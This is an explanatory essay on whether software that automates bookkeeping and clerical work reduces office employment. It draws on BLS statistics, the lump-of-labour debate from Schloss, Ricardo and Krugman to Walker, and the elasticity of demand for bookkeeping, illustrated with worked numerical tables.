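# Is the number of office jobs fixed when software automates bookkeeping and clerical work?

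## What does it mean to say that the number of office jobs is fixed or elastic?

Clerical work means recording, checking, filing and passing on information for an organisation. Machines have taken over parts of it since the nineteenth century, and people have argued about the effect on employment for about as long. One view is that an office has a fixed amount of this work, so whatever a machine does, people no longer do. The other is that when office work gets cheaper, organisations ask for more of it, or have money left for something else, where jobs grow instead. Both sides tend to switch between four different counts: the hours a task takes, the jobs in one occupation, all office jobs, and all jobs in the economy.

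Suppose a builders' merchant has one full-time bookkeeper, who processes 400 invoices and receipts a week. Each takes six minutes, so the work fills forty hours. The firm then buys software that reads the documents and enters them in the accounts. The bookkeeper still checks the entries and sorts out whatever does not match, which takes three minutes per document.

The hours per invoice have halved, but the effect on the number of bookkeeping jobs depends on what the owner does next. The owner may cut the bookkeeper to twenty hours a week, which halves the work but leaves the number of jobs unchanged. Or the owner may close the post and send the papers to an outside accounting firm, where one bookkeeper can now look after two merchants of this size, a workload that used to require two bookkeepers. Or the owner may start asking for things that were too much trouble before, such as a cash forecast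 every Monday, separate accounts for each yard, and reminders to late payers after a week instead of a quarter, which would keep the bookkeeper as busy as ever.

White-collar jobs, meaning office jobs of every kind from filing clerk to director, can rise while bookkeeping jobs fall. Suppose two merchants who each had a bookkeeper now share an outside one, and each spends the saving on a part-time buyer. There is one fewer bookkeeping job but one more white-collar job overall, because the two buyers also work in offices. If the merchants had hired part-time drivers instead, there would be one fewer white-collar job. Total employment, the number of people with jobs in the whole economy, also depends on whether the new hires were out of work or left other jobs, whether their old employers replaced them, and whether the bookkeeper who lost a job found another. Hours per invoice and bookkeeping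 jobs can therefore both fall while white-collar jobs rise and total employment stays the same.

### Quantity, hours and jobs

A piece of arithmetic connects hours to jobs:

jobs = quantity of output × hours per unit ÷ hours per worker

For the merchant before the software, 400 invoices × 0.1 hours ÷ 40 hours gives one job. Afterwards the middle term is 0.05. If the quantity stays at 400, the answer is half a job. At 500 it is a little over 0.6, at 800 it is back to one, and at 1,000 it is one and a quarter. (An invoice is a crude unit, since the Monday forecast is output too, but the sum works the same way with a better one.)

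The equation is true by definition, so it isn't evidence for either side, but it shows where they disagree. Software lowers the hours needed per unit of work, and the dispute is over whether the quantity of work then changes. The quantity is "elastic" if it changes and "fixed" if it doesn't. The usual wording, which calls the number of jobs fixed, is a little confusing, because if the quantity of work is fixed, the number of jobs falls.

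Jobs can still be lost when demand is elastic, meaning that firms buy more of the work as its price falls. Suppose software halves the time each invoice takes, and the number of invoices rises from 400 to 500. The bookkeeper's work still falls from 40 hours to 25. The number of invoices would have to double to restore the original 40 hours. Economists measure the response with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one per cent. If bookkeeping becomes 10 per cent cheaper and firms buy 5 per cent more of it, the elasticity is 0.5.

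The last term, hours per worker, deserves more attention than it gets. When the merchant cuts the bookkeeper to twenty hours, both the top and bottom of the fraction halve, so the number of jobs stays the same. Job statistics can therefore stay steady while people lose half their pay.

The equation holds for a single task, an occupation or a whole economy, and the quantity may be fixed at one level and elastic at another. Each invoice needs to be entered only once, so the number of invoices limits demand for that task. The amount of office work in general that firms might pay for has no obvious limit. For the whole economy, the quantity is everything that anyone buys.

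### Clerks, accountants and notaries

A task is one piece of work, such as entering an invoice. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, the US government's agency for employment figures, defines an occupation as "a set of activities or tasks that employees are paid to perform" in the *Frequently Asked Questions* on its survey of occupations. Software generally automates individual tasks, and how many jobs are lost as a result depends on how much of the occupation's work remains and what employers add to it.

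*Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' careers handbook, describes clerks who post transactions, receive and record cash and cheques, assign costs and income to accounts, produce balance sheets and totals, and reconcile figures that disagree. Some keep an organisation's entire books. Others, usually in larger companies, handle one part of the accounts, such as the bills the company has to pay, and auditing clerks check other people's postings for errors in arithmetic and coding. Many clerks also handle payroll, make purchases or follow up on overdue accounts. Entrants typically have some college education but no degree, and median pay in May 2025 was $50,670, almost exactly the median for all American workers.

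Accountants work with financial records that already exist. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Accountants and Auditors*, they check that financial statements are accurate and comply with the law, calculate the taxes an organisation owes, look for waste and signs of fraud, and advise managers on how to respond to their findings. External auditors, who work for a different organisation from the one they audit, tell investors and regulators whether its statements are correct. Most accountants need a bachelor's degree, and any accountant who files a report with the US securities regulator must hold a state licence. Their median pay in 2025 was $83,680.

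Intermediary work lets a transaction between other people go through, and nobody wants it for its own sake. A notary's work is a pure example. In the United States, a notary public is someone a state has authorised to check identities, witness signatures and take oaths, often as a sideline to other office work. In much of continental Europe and Latin America, a notary is a trained lawyer who draws up and authenticates documents such as property deeds and wills, and the law requires this for some transactions, often including the sale of a house. In both systems, the customer wants the house or the loan and puts up with the notary to get it. Much bookkeeping and some auditing are similar, though a manager may also want good accounts to run the business better.

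The official categories match these ideas only loosely. Intermediary work has no category of its own. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed people by detailed occupation, sex, race, and Hispanic or Latino ethnicity* groups the 96,000 people who search property titles with lawyers, and lists notaries under neither legal nor clerical occupations. The clerical group, "office and administrative support", had 16.4 million people in 2025, including 949,000 couriers and messengers and 371,000 mail carriers, who spend little of the day in an office.

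The term "white-collar" is even vaguer. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts 43.6 per cent of the 163.5 million people employed in 2025 in management, professional and related occupations. Adding the clerical group brings the white-collar share to about 54 per cent. Excluding the roughly 20 million people who work in education, libraries and health care, most of whom would not call themselves office workers, lowers it to about 42 per cent. Both definitions are reasonable, but they differ by more people than the clerical group contains.

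### Asking people and asking employers

The number of bookkeepers counted depends on which survey is used. For its household survey, the Bureau of Labor Statistics contacts about 60,000 households a month and counts each employed person once, including the self-employed. For its payroll survey, it collects data from about 121,000 businesses and public agencies and counts jobs, so a person on two payrolls is counted twice and a freelancer is not counted at all. The household survey is smaller and its monthly estimates are less precise. The Bureau's *Comparing employment from the BLS household and payroll surveys* reports that total employment has to change by about 600,000 in a month for the change to be statistically significant in the household survey, compared with 136,000 in the payroll survey.

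The payroll survey gives detail by industry. For occupations, the Bureau of Labor Statistics runs a separate, larger survey of employers, *Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics*, which counts full-time and part-time jobs but only those held by employees. The forecasts in the careers handbook use a third count, which includes the self-employed. Hyring's *bookkeeper salary in usa*, a commercial salary guide, reproduces the occupational survey's figure for bookkeeping clerks. The three figures for 2025 are as follows.

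| Count | What it counts | Self-employed | Bookkeeping clerks, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household survey | People, once each | Included | 1,254,000 |
| Employer survey | Jobs | Left out | 1,373,680 |
| Handbook forecasters | Jobs | Included | 1,532,400 |

The highest figure exceeds the lowest by 278,400, more than three times the loss the Bureau forecasts for this occupation over a decade. Part of the gap arises because a bookkeeper on the payroll of three small firms is one person but holds three jobs. However, the household survey includes freelance bookkeepers and the employer survey does not. That should make the household figure higher, but it is still the lowest of the three.

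The household survey has fewer clerks than the handbook but more accountants and auditors, with 1,766,000 in 2025 against the handbook's 1,579,800 in 2024. When clerks and accountants are added together, the two sources nearly agree, at about 3.0 and 3.1 million. This is only suggestive, because the years differ and the survey counts people while the handbook counts jobs. Still, the gap seems to come less from how many Americans keep accounts than from which of them are classified as accountants. Someone who does the books for a dental practice may well say "accountant" to an interviewer. The Bureau's staff classify the jobs employers report by duties, not by title, and could put the same person among the clerks.

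Software can move an employee across that boundary. The Bureau classifies someone who does the work of two occupations under the one that needs more skill. If the merchant's bookkeeper stops typing in invoices and starts analysing margins and advising the owner, the statistics may eventually show one fewer clerk and one more accountant, even though the merchant still employs the same person.

Comparing job counts over time is also difficult. The employer survey combines six rounds of answers collected over three years, so its May 2025 figures partly reflect what employers reported in late 2022, and a sudden change appears only gradually. The Bureau of Labor Statistics advises against using this survey to track trends. The household survey shows changes sooner but has few respondents in small occupations. For example, its 2025 table, rounded to the nearest thousand, shows zero survey researchers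 in the United States.

Comparing a figure from the employer survey with one from the household survey can be misleading. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *18.5 million office and administrative support jobs in May 2023* (2024) uses the employer survey, and comparing its figure with the household survey's 16.4 million for 2025 suggests a loss of about two million clerical jobs in two years. But the surveys differ even within a single year. Clerical work made up 11.4 per cent of all jobs in the employer survey, according to the Bureau's *Major occupational groups as a percentage of total employment, May 2025*, but about 10 per cent of all workers in the household survey for 2025.

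### The two claims

The argument that automation removes office jobs starts from the limited need for clerical work. A merchant needs the books kept correctly only once, so cheaper bookkeeping mostly means a smaller bill. The clerks who lose their jobs are trained in the tasks the software now does, and other offices in town are buying the same software. The owner may keep the savings or spend them on stock or more software instead of office wages. Any hiring that follows may happen elsewhere, years later, and for people with different training. This argument can hold even if the total amount of work in the economy is not fixed, as long as clerical work is limited and clerks cannot easily move to another kind of work.

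The opposing case is that automation frees money and time for other work. The wages that the merchant no longer pays for data entry stay in the economy as lower prices, higher profits or better pay for the remaining staff, and when somebody spends or invests that money, it becomes other people's income. Another employer can use the bookkeeper's forty hours. Cheaper records may also bring in new customers, such as a builder with one van who used to keep receipts in a shoebox and now pays for monthly accounts. Economists who argue this way call the belief in a fixed amount of work the "lump of labour" fallacy. They see low-value office work as a cost, and think that removing it makes room for work people want more. Their claim is about total employment, so it can hold even if the people who lose their jobs have a bad few years.

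The Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes a fixed amount of work for bookkeeping clerks but not for accountants. It expects 85,600 fewer jobs for bookkeeping clerks by 2035, a fall of 6 per cent, because software lets fewer employees do "the same amount of work". For accountants, it expects automation to raise efficiency without reducing overall demand, and projects 72,800 more jobs by 2034, a rise of 5 per cent. Both are assumptions about the first term of the equation. The accountant projection is weaker evidence of elasticity than it looks, because the growth comes from globalisation, a larger economy and complicated tax rules, which would increase demand for accountants whether or not accounting became cheaper.

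The two forecasts nearly offset each other, for a net loss of 12,800 jobs out of about 3.1 million, though the decades they cover begin a year apart. Even as bookkeeping jobs decline, the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects about 144,100 openings for bookkeeping clerks each year, all to replace people who retire or move to other work. In principle, the whole decline could therefore happen without any employer dismissing anyone.

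## Is it a fallacy to think there is a fixed amount of work?

Critics often accuse people who worry about automation of the lump-of-labour fallacy, the belief that there is a fixed amount of work. Sometimes they are right, but often the worry is narrower, about one trade or one bad year. The usual refutation, that the total amount of work can grow, doesn't address these narrower claims.

### Washers, working hours and machines

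In 1891 David Schloss, a British investigator of working conditions, published an article on why working men disliked piece-work, which is pay per item instead of per hour. In it, a man who made washers on a boring machine in a dockyard told a visitor that he had been making about twice as many since going on piece-work. He said he knew this was wrong, because "I am taking away the work of another man", but that his union had given him permission. Schloss called the belief behind this answer "the theory of the Lump of Labour".

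Schloss thought the theory absurd. If holding back created jobs, he argued, farmers could create more by giving up steam ploughs for iron ones, then iron for wooden ones, and finally scratching the ground with their fingers. He also reported practical reasons for holding back. Unemployed members drew on the union's funds, and a man in real distress might accept lower pay and bring down everyone's wages. Those reasons require only that the extra washers leave somebody in the trade idle for a while, not that the amount of work in the whole country is fixed. That might well have happened, since a dockyard needs washers in proportion to its ships, and cheaper washers don't lead anyone to order another ship.

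The idea of a fixed amount of work is older than the phrase "lump of labour". After rioters in Lancashire attacked cotton machinery in 1779, the magistrate Dorning Rasbotham wrote a pamphlet that said they believed in "a certain quantity of labour to be performed". He answered that cheaper goods find new customers. *'A Certain Quantity of Labour to be Performed'*, a post on the American economics blog Angry Bear, compares this with an 1827 count, according to which cotton employment in Britain had grown from under 30,000 to nearly a million in fifty years. Rasbotham was right about cotton. The post also quotes Thomas Chalmers, a Scottish churchman, who argued in 1820 that cheaper labour would not much extend the quantity of work. His claim was about elasticity, and the cotton figures don't refute it for trades where customers respond less to price.

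Schloss said that his article had nothing to do with the length of the working day, and he favoured an eight-hour day himself. The phrase "lump of labour" became attached to working hours anyway. Tom Walker, a union representative who has spent years studying the phrase, recounts this history in *The "Lump-of-Labor" Case Against Work-Sharing* (2000). Some campaigners for the eight-hour day had promised that it would create jobs for the unemployed. John Rae, who also supported a shorter day, attacked that promise in 1894, largely because he expected rested workers to get as much done in less time. Employers' associations and newspapers liked his conclusion, and textbook writers later taught students to refute the "lump" as an argument for shorter hours.

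The label then came to be used more widely. The Belgian economist Walter Van Trier, whose summary of Walker's work appears in Angry Bear's *LOMPIGHEID*, lists the questions that now prompt it: whether later retirement keeps the young out of work, whether migrants take jobs, and whether moving factories abroad destroys jobs at home. Machines, the subject of Rasbotham's pamphlet, are again blamed for job losses too.

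### Ricardo's machine

Someone can conclude that machines reduce employment without believing in a fixed amount of work. David Ricardo, the leading British economist of his day, did so in 1821, in a chapter called "On Machinery" that he added to the third edition of *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. He began by retracting his earlier opinion. He had supposed that if the same workers could make four times as many stockings, and people bought only twice as many, some workers would have to leave the stocking trade. But he had thought that the capital that used to pay them would still exist, and that its owners would use it to employ them at something else.

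He changed his mind by working through an example. A capitalist has £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 goes on a year's wages. The workers produce food and other necessities worth £15,000. The capitalist consumes £2,000 of this as profit and has £13,000 left to pay the workers again. One year, the capitalist has half of them build a machine. By the end of that year, they have built a machine worth £7,500, and the other half have produced £7,500 worth of necessities. The capitalist still has £20,000 in all after taking £2,000 in profit, but only £5,500 of it is available for wages, so more than half the workers lose their jobs.

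The remaining workers, using the machine, need to produce only £7,500 of goods a year to maintain the profit. Total output therefore falls while profit does not, which Ricardo had previously thought impossible. He concluded that the labouring class's fear of machinery was "not founded on prejudice and error".

The example assumes that wages come out of a stock of goods set aside in advance, an idea economists abandoned later in the century. Its conclusion has held up better. Walker, in *Facts or Fallacies Part III*, notes that two of the best-known economists of the twentieth century, Paul Samuelson and John Hicks, defended Ricardo's reasoning, though Samuelson added that it would be wrong to expect every such invention to reduce the demand for labour. Ricardo didn't expect that either. He thought cheaper goods would help owners save, and that the new capital would in time re-employ some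 or all of the displaced workers. He also opposed discouraging machinery, because the capital would then go abroad and employ nobody at home. Re-employment may take a long time, however. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) describe conditions in Manchester in the 1830s as appalling and think prosperity spread more widely only after about 1850.

### Hot dogs and buns

*The Accidental Theorist* (1997), a short magazine column by the American economist Paul Krugman, is the clearest modern statement of the economists' case. Krugman imagines an economy with 120 million workers, all employed, that makes only hot dogs and buns. Consumers insist on one bun with each hot dog. A hot dog or a bun takes one worker two days to make, so 60 million workers make 30 million hot dogs a day and the other 60 million make 30 million buns.

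Then somebody finds a way to make a hot dog in one day. Krugman supposes that people use the gain to eat more, and that consumption rises to 40 million hot dogs with buns. Making the hot dogs now takes 40 million workers and making the buns takes 80 million. Hot-dog employment has fallen by a third, even though output has risen by the same fraction. A journalist tours the hot-dog factories, finds that 20 million jobs have disappeared, and writes a long book predicting similar losses in the rest of the economy. (Krugman was referring to William Greider's *One World, Ready or Not*.) The journalist has overlooked the 20 million new jobs in buns. If bun-making speeds up by the same amount, people can eat 60 million hot dogs with buns a day, and each trade again employs 60 million workers.

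Krugman calls the journalist's mistake a fallacy of composition, the assumption that what is true of a part must be true of the whole. He thought the story resembled recent American history. Since 1970, manufacturing and service output had both roughly doubled, manufacturing employment had fallen slightly, service employment had risen by 90 per cent, and the economy had added over 45 million jobs.

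The British economist Richard Layard stated the same point as a rule in 1986: "The one fatal heresy in economic analysis is to take output as given." Walker quotes the passage in full under his pen name, Sandwichman, in *If There Is Any Such Thing*. Under Layard's rule, no one may argue that higher output per worker reduces employment because a given output then needs fewer people, unless they first have a theory of what determines output. The rule is a good one, and it applies to optimists too. It still allows someone to predict job losses if they can explain why output won't grow, or won't grow enough. Ricardo had such an explanation, and so does a bookkeeper who points out that each invoice needs entering only once.

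### What has to be true for the parable to work

Full employment in Krugman's parable depends on consumption rising from 30 million hot dogs to 40 million. If people had kept eating 30 million, hot dogs would have employed 30 million people and buns 60 million, leaving the other 30 million without work. Krugman argues that if an economy produces twice as much and sells it all, people earn twice as much, and he sees no reason they wouldn't spend twice as much. He accepts that recessions happen, but blames them on people trying to hold more cash than there is in circulation, and says that issuing more money can usually cure them. Full employment in the parable therefore also depends on a central bank issuing enough money when people try to hold more cash.

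He doesn't consider that people content with 30 million hot dogs could share out the remaining work, so that all 120 million workers keep their jobs and take every fourth day off.

The parable also needs 20 million people to move from making hot dogs to making buns. Krugman assumes they can do so without retraining, relocating or taking a pay cut, because every worker in his economy can do either job equally well. *Examining the "Lump of Labor" Fallacy Using a Simple Economic Model* (2020), a lesson for students from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, makes the standard case but warns that people with specialised skills may drop out of the labour force or have to start again in another industry or region. It adds that if wages are too high to employ everyone who wants to work, either wages will fall or productivity will rise until employers want to hire them all. Employment can therefore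 recover fully while many people earn less than they used to.

Robert Hoxie, an economist at Chicago who studied trade unions in the 1910s, accepted the textbook argument for the whole economy over a long period. But he thought it left unionists unmoved because, for workers, "there is no society as a whole, and no long run". A 55-year-old bookkeeper who has lost a job may feel much the same about new openings for software engineers. Krugman also assumes that people, rather than more machines, will make the extra buns, which the economist Daniel Susskind disputes.

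The Forward's *What Globalization Has Wrought* objects to Krugman's parable on the grounds that American manufacturing went on to lose nearly a third of its jobs in a decade and that most Americans' incomes stagnated or fell over several decades. The lost factory jobs are a poor objection, because the parable is about an industry that loses jobs while another gains them. Stagnant incomes are a better objection, because Krugman's calculation leaves out who gets the extra hot dogs.

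### Walker's case against the charge

Walker's main complaint is that economists convict people of a belief without showing that they hold it. His example is a 1996 paper on shorter hours in Germany by the economist Jennifer Hunt, who described a "wide-spread popular belief" in work-sharing and said that it was usually based on the idea of a fixed amount of work. She named nobody who had said so. Supporters of shorter hours have denied it for more than a century, according to Walker, and when he put the question to one of them, the American economist Dean Baker, he got another denial. Baker's reply, which appears in Walker, in *Facts or Fallacies?*, was that he assumed no fixed amount of labour but that in a downturn there is too little demand for it. (Baker still argues along these lines. Baker (2026), in *Big insight for the AI will take all the jobs gang*, reminds people who expect AI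 to take all the jobs that working hours can change.)

Walker also finds that economists disagree about why the supposed belief is wrong. Hunt argued that limits on hours make labour less attractive to firms, which then use less of it. Layard and two colleagues argued in 1991 that shorter hours might lower unemployment at first but would push up inflation, and that the government would then let unemployment rise again to stop it. Three economics dictionaries that Walker consulted each give a different mistake: overlooking wages, underrating what government policy can do to stimulate the economy, and ignoring new wants and new industries. This disagreement is awkward, but less damaging than Walker thinks, because a belief can be false for several reasons. It does mean that using the label "lump of labour" is a poor substitute for an argument. Someone who objects to a shorter week because it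 would raise inflation should say so and give evidence that it would.

Part of his critique concerns a theory of working hours that Sydney Chapman, a professor at Manchester, set out in 1909. In this theory, an extra hour adds to today's output but leaves the worker more tired tomorrow, and if the day is too long, total output falls. Chapman argued that a free market would settle on hours that were too long. An employer who shortened the day would bear the cost of letting workers rest, but a rival could then hire them away for slightly higher pay. Workers would look at this week's wages and overlook the effect of long hours on their later efficiency. If Chapman was right, shorter hours can raise output per hour and lower the cost of each item, so that firms sell more and need more staff, much as efficiency creates jobs in Krugman's parable.

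Walker quantifies this using 1962 estimates by the American economist Edward Denison. Denison thought a worker's weekly output peaked at 48.6 hours a week and output per hour at 33.9. By interpolating between them, Walker calculates that cutting the week from 42 hours to 37.8 would reduce output per worker by 5.6 per cent and raise output per hour by 4.9 per cent. Producing the same total as before would take 5.9 per cent more full-time workers. The estimates are old, and a straight line between two of them is weak support for a policy. The last step also assumes that output is fixed, which is Layard's heresy, although Walker adds that lower costs should increase sales.

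### The economists' reply

Economists accused of criticising a belief that nobody holds can answer that they are criticising an assumption people make without stating it. If someone adds up the hours that software will save, divides by forty and presents the result as the number of jobs the country will lose, they have assumed that output won't change, even if they would deny it when asked. Walker accepts that this happens and has found at least one clear case, from the 1880s, but he thinks such cases are rare and wants the accuser to prove each one. One of his readers objected that the fallacy can be real even if people overuse the label, which seems fair.

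The economists' practical objection to shorter hours is that employers pay some costs per employee rather than per hour, such as recruitment and, in the United States, health insurance. Sharing the same work among more people therefore costs more. Walker answers that if a fifth of labour costs are of this kind, the extra staff in his example would raise the hourly cost by 1.2 per cent, well below the gain in productivity. He concedes that the cost would come at once and the gain only later, which may be decisive for an employer with wages to pay in the meantime.

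The long-run record also supports the economists' view. In 1900, 41 per cent of American workers were in agriculture, and by 2000 the figure was 2 per cent. If the total amount of work had been fixed, machinery would have left about two in five workers without a job. Instead, the St. Louis Fed points out, total employment grew along with the labour force, though it fluctuated with recessions.

### Three claims under one name

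Much of the disagreement comes from treating different claims as one. The claim that an economy has a fixed amount of work forever is false, as the history of farming shows.

The claim that work is limited for a time, because spending is short, is sometimes true. In a slump, a firm that saves a bookkeeper's wages may leave the money in the bank, and other firms with idle staff have no reason to hire the bookkeeper. Even the St. Louis Fed's lesson says that spending determines employment in the short run. Krugman, who wrote in 2003 that economists view the lump of labour "with contempt", said in 2009 that subsidies for job-sharing deserved consideration. He would have preferred a large enough dose of government spending, but Congress wasn't going to provide it. "Fixed" is still too strong a word for this situation, because a government or central bank can raise spending. The short run can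 drag on, though: by Walker's figures, the United States had slightly fewer jobs outside farming in September 2010 than in December 1999, although output had grown by about a fifth. (A reader replied that he had compared the top of a boom with the aftermath of a crash.)

Whether the amount of work in one occupation is fixed depends on how its customers respond to price. Edward Arnos, a student of Hoxie's, asked officials of the Chicago carpenters' unions about their rules and heard something very close to Schloss's theory. They told him that there was a certain amount of carpentry to do in Chicago, determined by the city's population. One official explained that high prices would not drive anybody into a tent, and low prices would not persuade anybody to take a second house. Yet one of the people Arnos interviewed admitted that he would buy a car if the price dropped to a hundred dollars,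 and that this would make work for mechanics. Arnos concluded that the unions were right about goods whose sales hardly respond to price, such as salt and carpentry, and that their opponents were right about goods like cars.

Showing that the amount of work in the whole economy isn't fixed doesn't settle whether the number of jobs in one occupation is. Suppose an economy has 100 workers, ten of them clerks, and software halves the time each record takes. If firms want the same number of records as before, they need five clerks. If they want three times as many, they need fifteen. All 100 people have work in both cases, provided that spending holds up and people can change jobs, so total employment can't be used to work out how many clerks there are. The journalist in Krugman's parable wrongly drew a conclusion about the whole economy from hot dogs alone. An economist who tells bookkeepers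 that their jobs are safe because total employment has always recovered makes the reverse mistake of drawing a conclusion about one occupation from the whole economy.

The farming figures are the standard proof that the total amount of work is not fixed, but they also show that the amount of farm work nearly was. When food gets cheaper, people don't eat twenty times as much. Ricardo quotes Adam Smith's remark that the size of the stomach limits how much food anyone wants, while the appetite for clothes, houses and furniture has no obvious end. Demand for bookkeeping could be limited like demand for food or open-ended like demand for furniture, depending on what businesses would do with more of it.

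## When does cheaper bookkeeping lead to more bookkeeping work?

Cheaper bookkeeping creates more work for bookkeepers only if firms buy much more of it. In the simplest case, the price elasticity of demand has to be above one for bookkeeping jobs to grow, and in most offices it has to be higher than that.

### The break-even elasticity

Let A be the output of an hour's work, so that each set of books takes 1/A hours. Suppose that wages are the only cost, that the hourly wage stays the same, and that competition keeps the price down to cost. The price of a set of books is then proportional to 1/A as well, and halves if A doubles. If the elasticity is a constant e, the quantity that firms buy is proportional to the price raised to the power −e, which works out as A^e. Multiplying the quantity by the hours per set gives the amount of work:

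hours of work ∝ A^e × 1/A = A^(e − 1)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". If e is above one, the exponent is positive and work grows as output per hour rises. If e is below one, work shrinks. Bessen (2018), in *AI and Jobs*, gets the same result for small changes: when output per hour rises by 1 per cent, employment changes by e − 1 per cent. (James Bessen is an economist at Boston University's law school, and much of the evidence on this question is his.)

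The dividing line is an elasticity of one because of how total spending responds to price. If labor is the only cost, everything firms spend on bookkeeping goes to bookkeepers' pay. At an elasticity of one, a lower price leaves total spending unchanged, so it pays for the same number of hours.

If software halves the hours needed for each set of books, the effect on total hours depends on the elasticity of demand. At an elasticity of 0.5, firms buy 41 per cent more sets, and total hours fall by 29 per cent. At 1, they buy twice as many, and total hours are unchanged. At 1.5, they buy 2.8 times as many, and total hours rise by 41 per cent.

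### Rent, licences and profit

Wages are rarely the whole cost of bookkeeping, because an outside firm's price also covers its office, insurance, software and profit. If labour is a share s of the price, a 1 per cent saving in hours cuts the price by only s per cent, and customers with a demand elasticity of e buy about e × s per cent more. Work therefore grows only if e × s is more than one, which means e must be greater than 1/s. If labour is 60 per cent of the price, e has to exceed 1.67.

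That rule holds only for small changes, and halving the hours is a large one. If a set of books cost £100, of which £60 was labour, halving the hours lowers the price to £70. Labour is then £30, or 43 per cent of the price, so a further 1 per cent cut in hours lowers the price by a smaller percentage than before. For the whole change, the break-even elasticity is about 1.94.

| Elasticity | Change in work if labour is the whole price | Change in work if labour is 60 per cent |
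|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −29% | −40% |
| 1 | none | −29% |
| 1.5 | +41% | −15% |
| 1.94 | +92% | none |

Even the last column understates the elasticity needed, because it treats the software as free. If the licence adds back £10, the price falls only to £80, and the elasticity would have to be about 3.1 for bookkeepers to have as much work as before.

The sums also hold only if customers get the saving. According to Statistics Canada's *Accounting Services Price Index*, Canadian prices for bookkeeping, payroll and general accounting were 6.6 per cent higher in 2014 than in 2010. These figures are old and aren't adjusted for general inflation, so the real price may not have risen. Still, anyone who expects cheaper bookkeeping to bring in new customers should check that its price has fallen, not just the cost of producing it. A merchant who employs a bookkeeper gets the saving directly, through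 a lower wage bill.

### One set of books per firm

A merchant wants bookkeeping because selling timber and bricks requires it, so demand for bookkeeping is derived demand. The standard account of derived demand is in *Principles of Economics* (1890) by the Cambridge economist Alfred Marshall, who pointed out that builders want plasterers only because people want houses.

Marshall argued that a shortage of plasterers could raise their pay a great deal if builders had no good substitute for plaster, if people would pay more for a house rather than go without, and if plastering was a small part of the cost. It would also help if the other trades would accept less pay. He thought that even a 50 per cent rise in plasterers' wages would hardly reduce demand, because it would add so little to the price of a house.

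The argument about small shares works in reverse when the price falls. Suppose bookkeeping is 1 per cent of the builders' merchant's costs. Halving its price lowers those costs by half a per cent. If the merchant passes the whole saving on to customers, and their price elasticity of demand is as high as 2, sales rise by 1 per cent and invoices by roughly the same. Invoices would have to rise by 100 per cent to make up for the halved price of bookkeeping.

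An example in Marshall's footnotes fits basic record-keeping even better. A cutler needs only one handle for each knife, however cheap handles become. Similarly, each firm needs only one set of books, often because the law requires it. *The co-production of accounting services* (Jemine, Puyou and Bouvet, 2023) distinguishes this compliance work, meaning bookkeeping and financial reporting, from advisory work such as analysis and forecasting. A firm that already meets its legal obligations has little reason to buy more compliance work when the price drops.

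People who sell accounting seem to agree. CPA Trendlines' *How to Leverage Demand In Your Pricing* (2022), an article from an American trade publisher, warns that special prices rarely create demand for professional services. It gives the example of a law firm offering a discount on divorces, which wouldn't lead happily married couples to seek one. A discount can win clients from a competing accountant, but that doesn't increase the total amount of accounting work in the town.

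None of this is a measurement. A published price elasticity for bookkeeping or accounting services is hard to find, and there may not be a good one. CPA Trendlines reports that most accounting firms have had trouble estimating demand for their own services. Catenazzo, Fragnière and Guillaume-Gentil (2014), in *Satisfaction and pricing for accounting services to very small enterprises*, asked the directors of very small companies in Geneva about their accountants, and 153 of 1,018 replied. Most outsourced their accounting and were satisfied with it, but that doesn't show how much more they would buy at half the price. *Accounting Services*, a market-research vendor's profile of the American industry, attributes demand to new businesses, corporate complexity and personal income and doesn't mention price, which is weak evidence pointing the same way.

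Research on AI has mostly estimated how "exposed" jobs are. As the magazine The Argument explains, these estimates are about which tasks AI could do. At best they help to predict A. They contain no information about e, which is needed to turn a saving in hours into a number of jobs.

### What firms might do with more

If demand for bookkeeping is elastic, the extra demand has to come from work that firms don't yet buy. Marshall also allowed for this, writing that some plastering may be indispensable, but that people are often unsure how much to have in a house and choose less when it is expensive. Similarly, a merchant has to keep one set of books, but the price may partly determine how detailed they are and how often somebody updates them.

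Cheaper bookkeeping may bring in new customers, such as a builder who keeps receipts in a shoebox and may have decided that proper monthly accounts weren't worth the money. This adds to demand only until there are no such businesses left to win over. Existing customers may also want more frequent reports. A merchant who moves from quarterly to weekly accounts gets thirteen times as many, but demand for reports can be this elastic without adding any work if the software produces each one at the press of a button. The extra reports do add work if a clerk has to chase missing receipts every week instead of once a quarter.

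Owners might also ask "what if" questions, such as what would happen to their cash if timber prices rose by 10 per cent, or whether the second yard would survive a bad winter. Demand for answers has no obvious limit, because each answer tends to suggest another question. It is less clear that bookkeeping clerks would be the ones answering.

### Demand that fills up

The elasticity of demand can change as the price falls. Bessen modelled this to explain why cotton, steel and car manufacturing in the United States added jobs for decades and later lost them, though machines were saving labour in both periods.

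Bessen starts from the French engineer Jules Dupuit's 1844 observation that when stone gets cheaper, people find new uses for it, replacing brick or wood and paving roads. Bessen applies this to cloth. People will pay a high price for their first set of clothes, but they buy cloth for curtains only when it is cheap. While the price is high, people can't afford many of the uses they would like, so a price cut adds a lot of demand. Once they have most of the cloth they want, a further cut adds very little. He shows that for several common distributions of value across uses, demand is elastic above some price and inelastic below it.

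We can apply the simplest of these to bookkeeping. Suppose a town has 100 small firms, and the most each would pay for monthly accounts ranges evenly from nothing to £400. The only cost is labour, at £20 an hour. As software cuts the hours needed to prepare the accounts, the price falls and more firms buy them.

| Monthly price | Hours per firm | Firms that buy | Total hours | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
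| £300 | 15 | 25 | 375 | 3 |
| £200 | 10 | 50 | 500 | 1 |
| £100 | 5 | 75 | 375 | 0.33 |
| £40 | 2 | 90 | 180 | 0.11 |

The first improvement increases the amount of bookkeeping work, but later ones reduce it, even though the firms are the same and each improvement does the same kind of thing. A bookkeeper who gained clients from the last round of software could easily make the mistake of expecting to gain more from the next.

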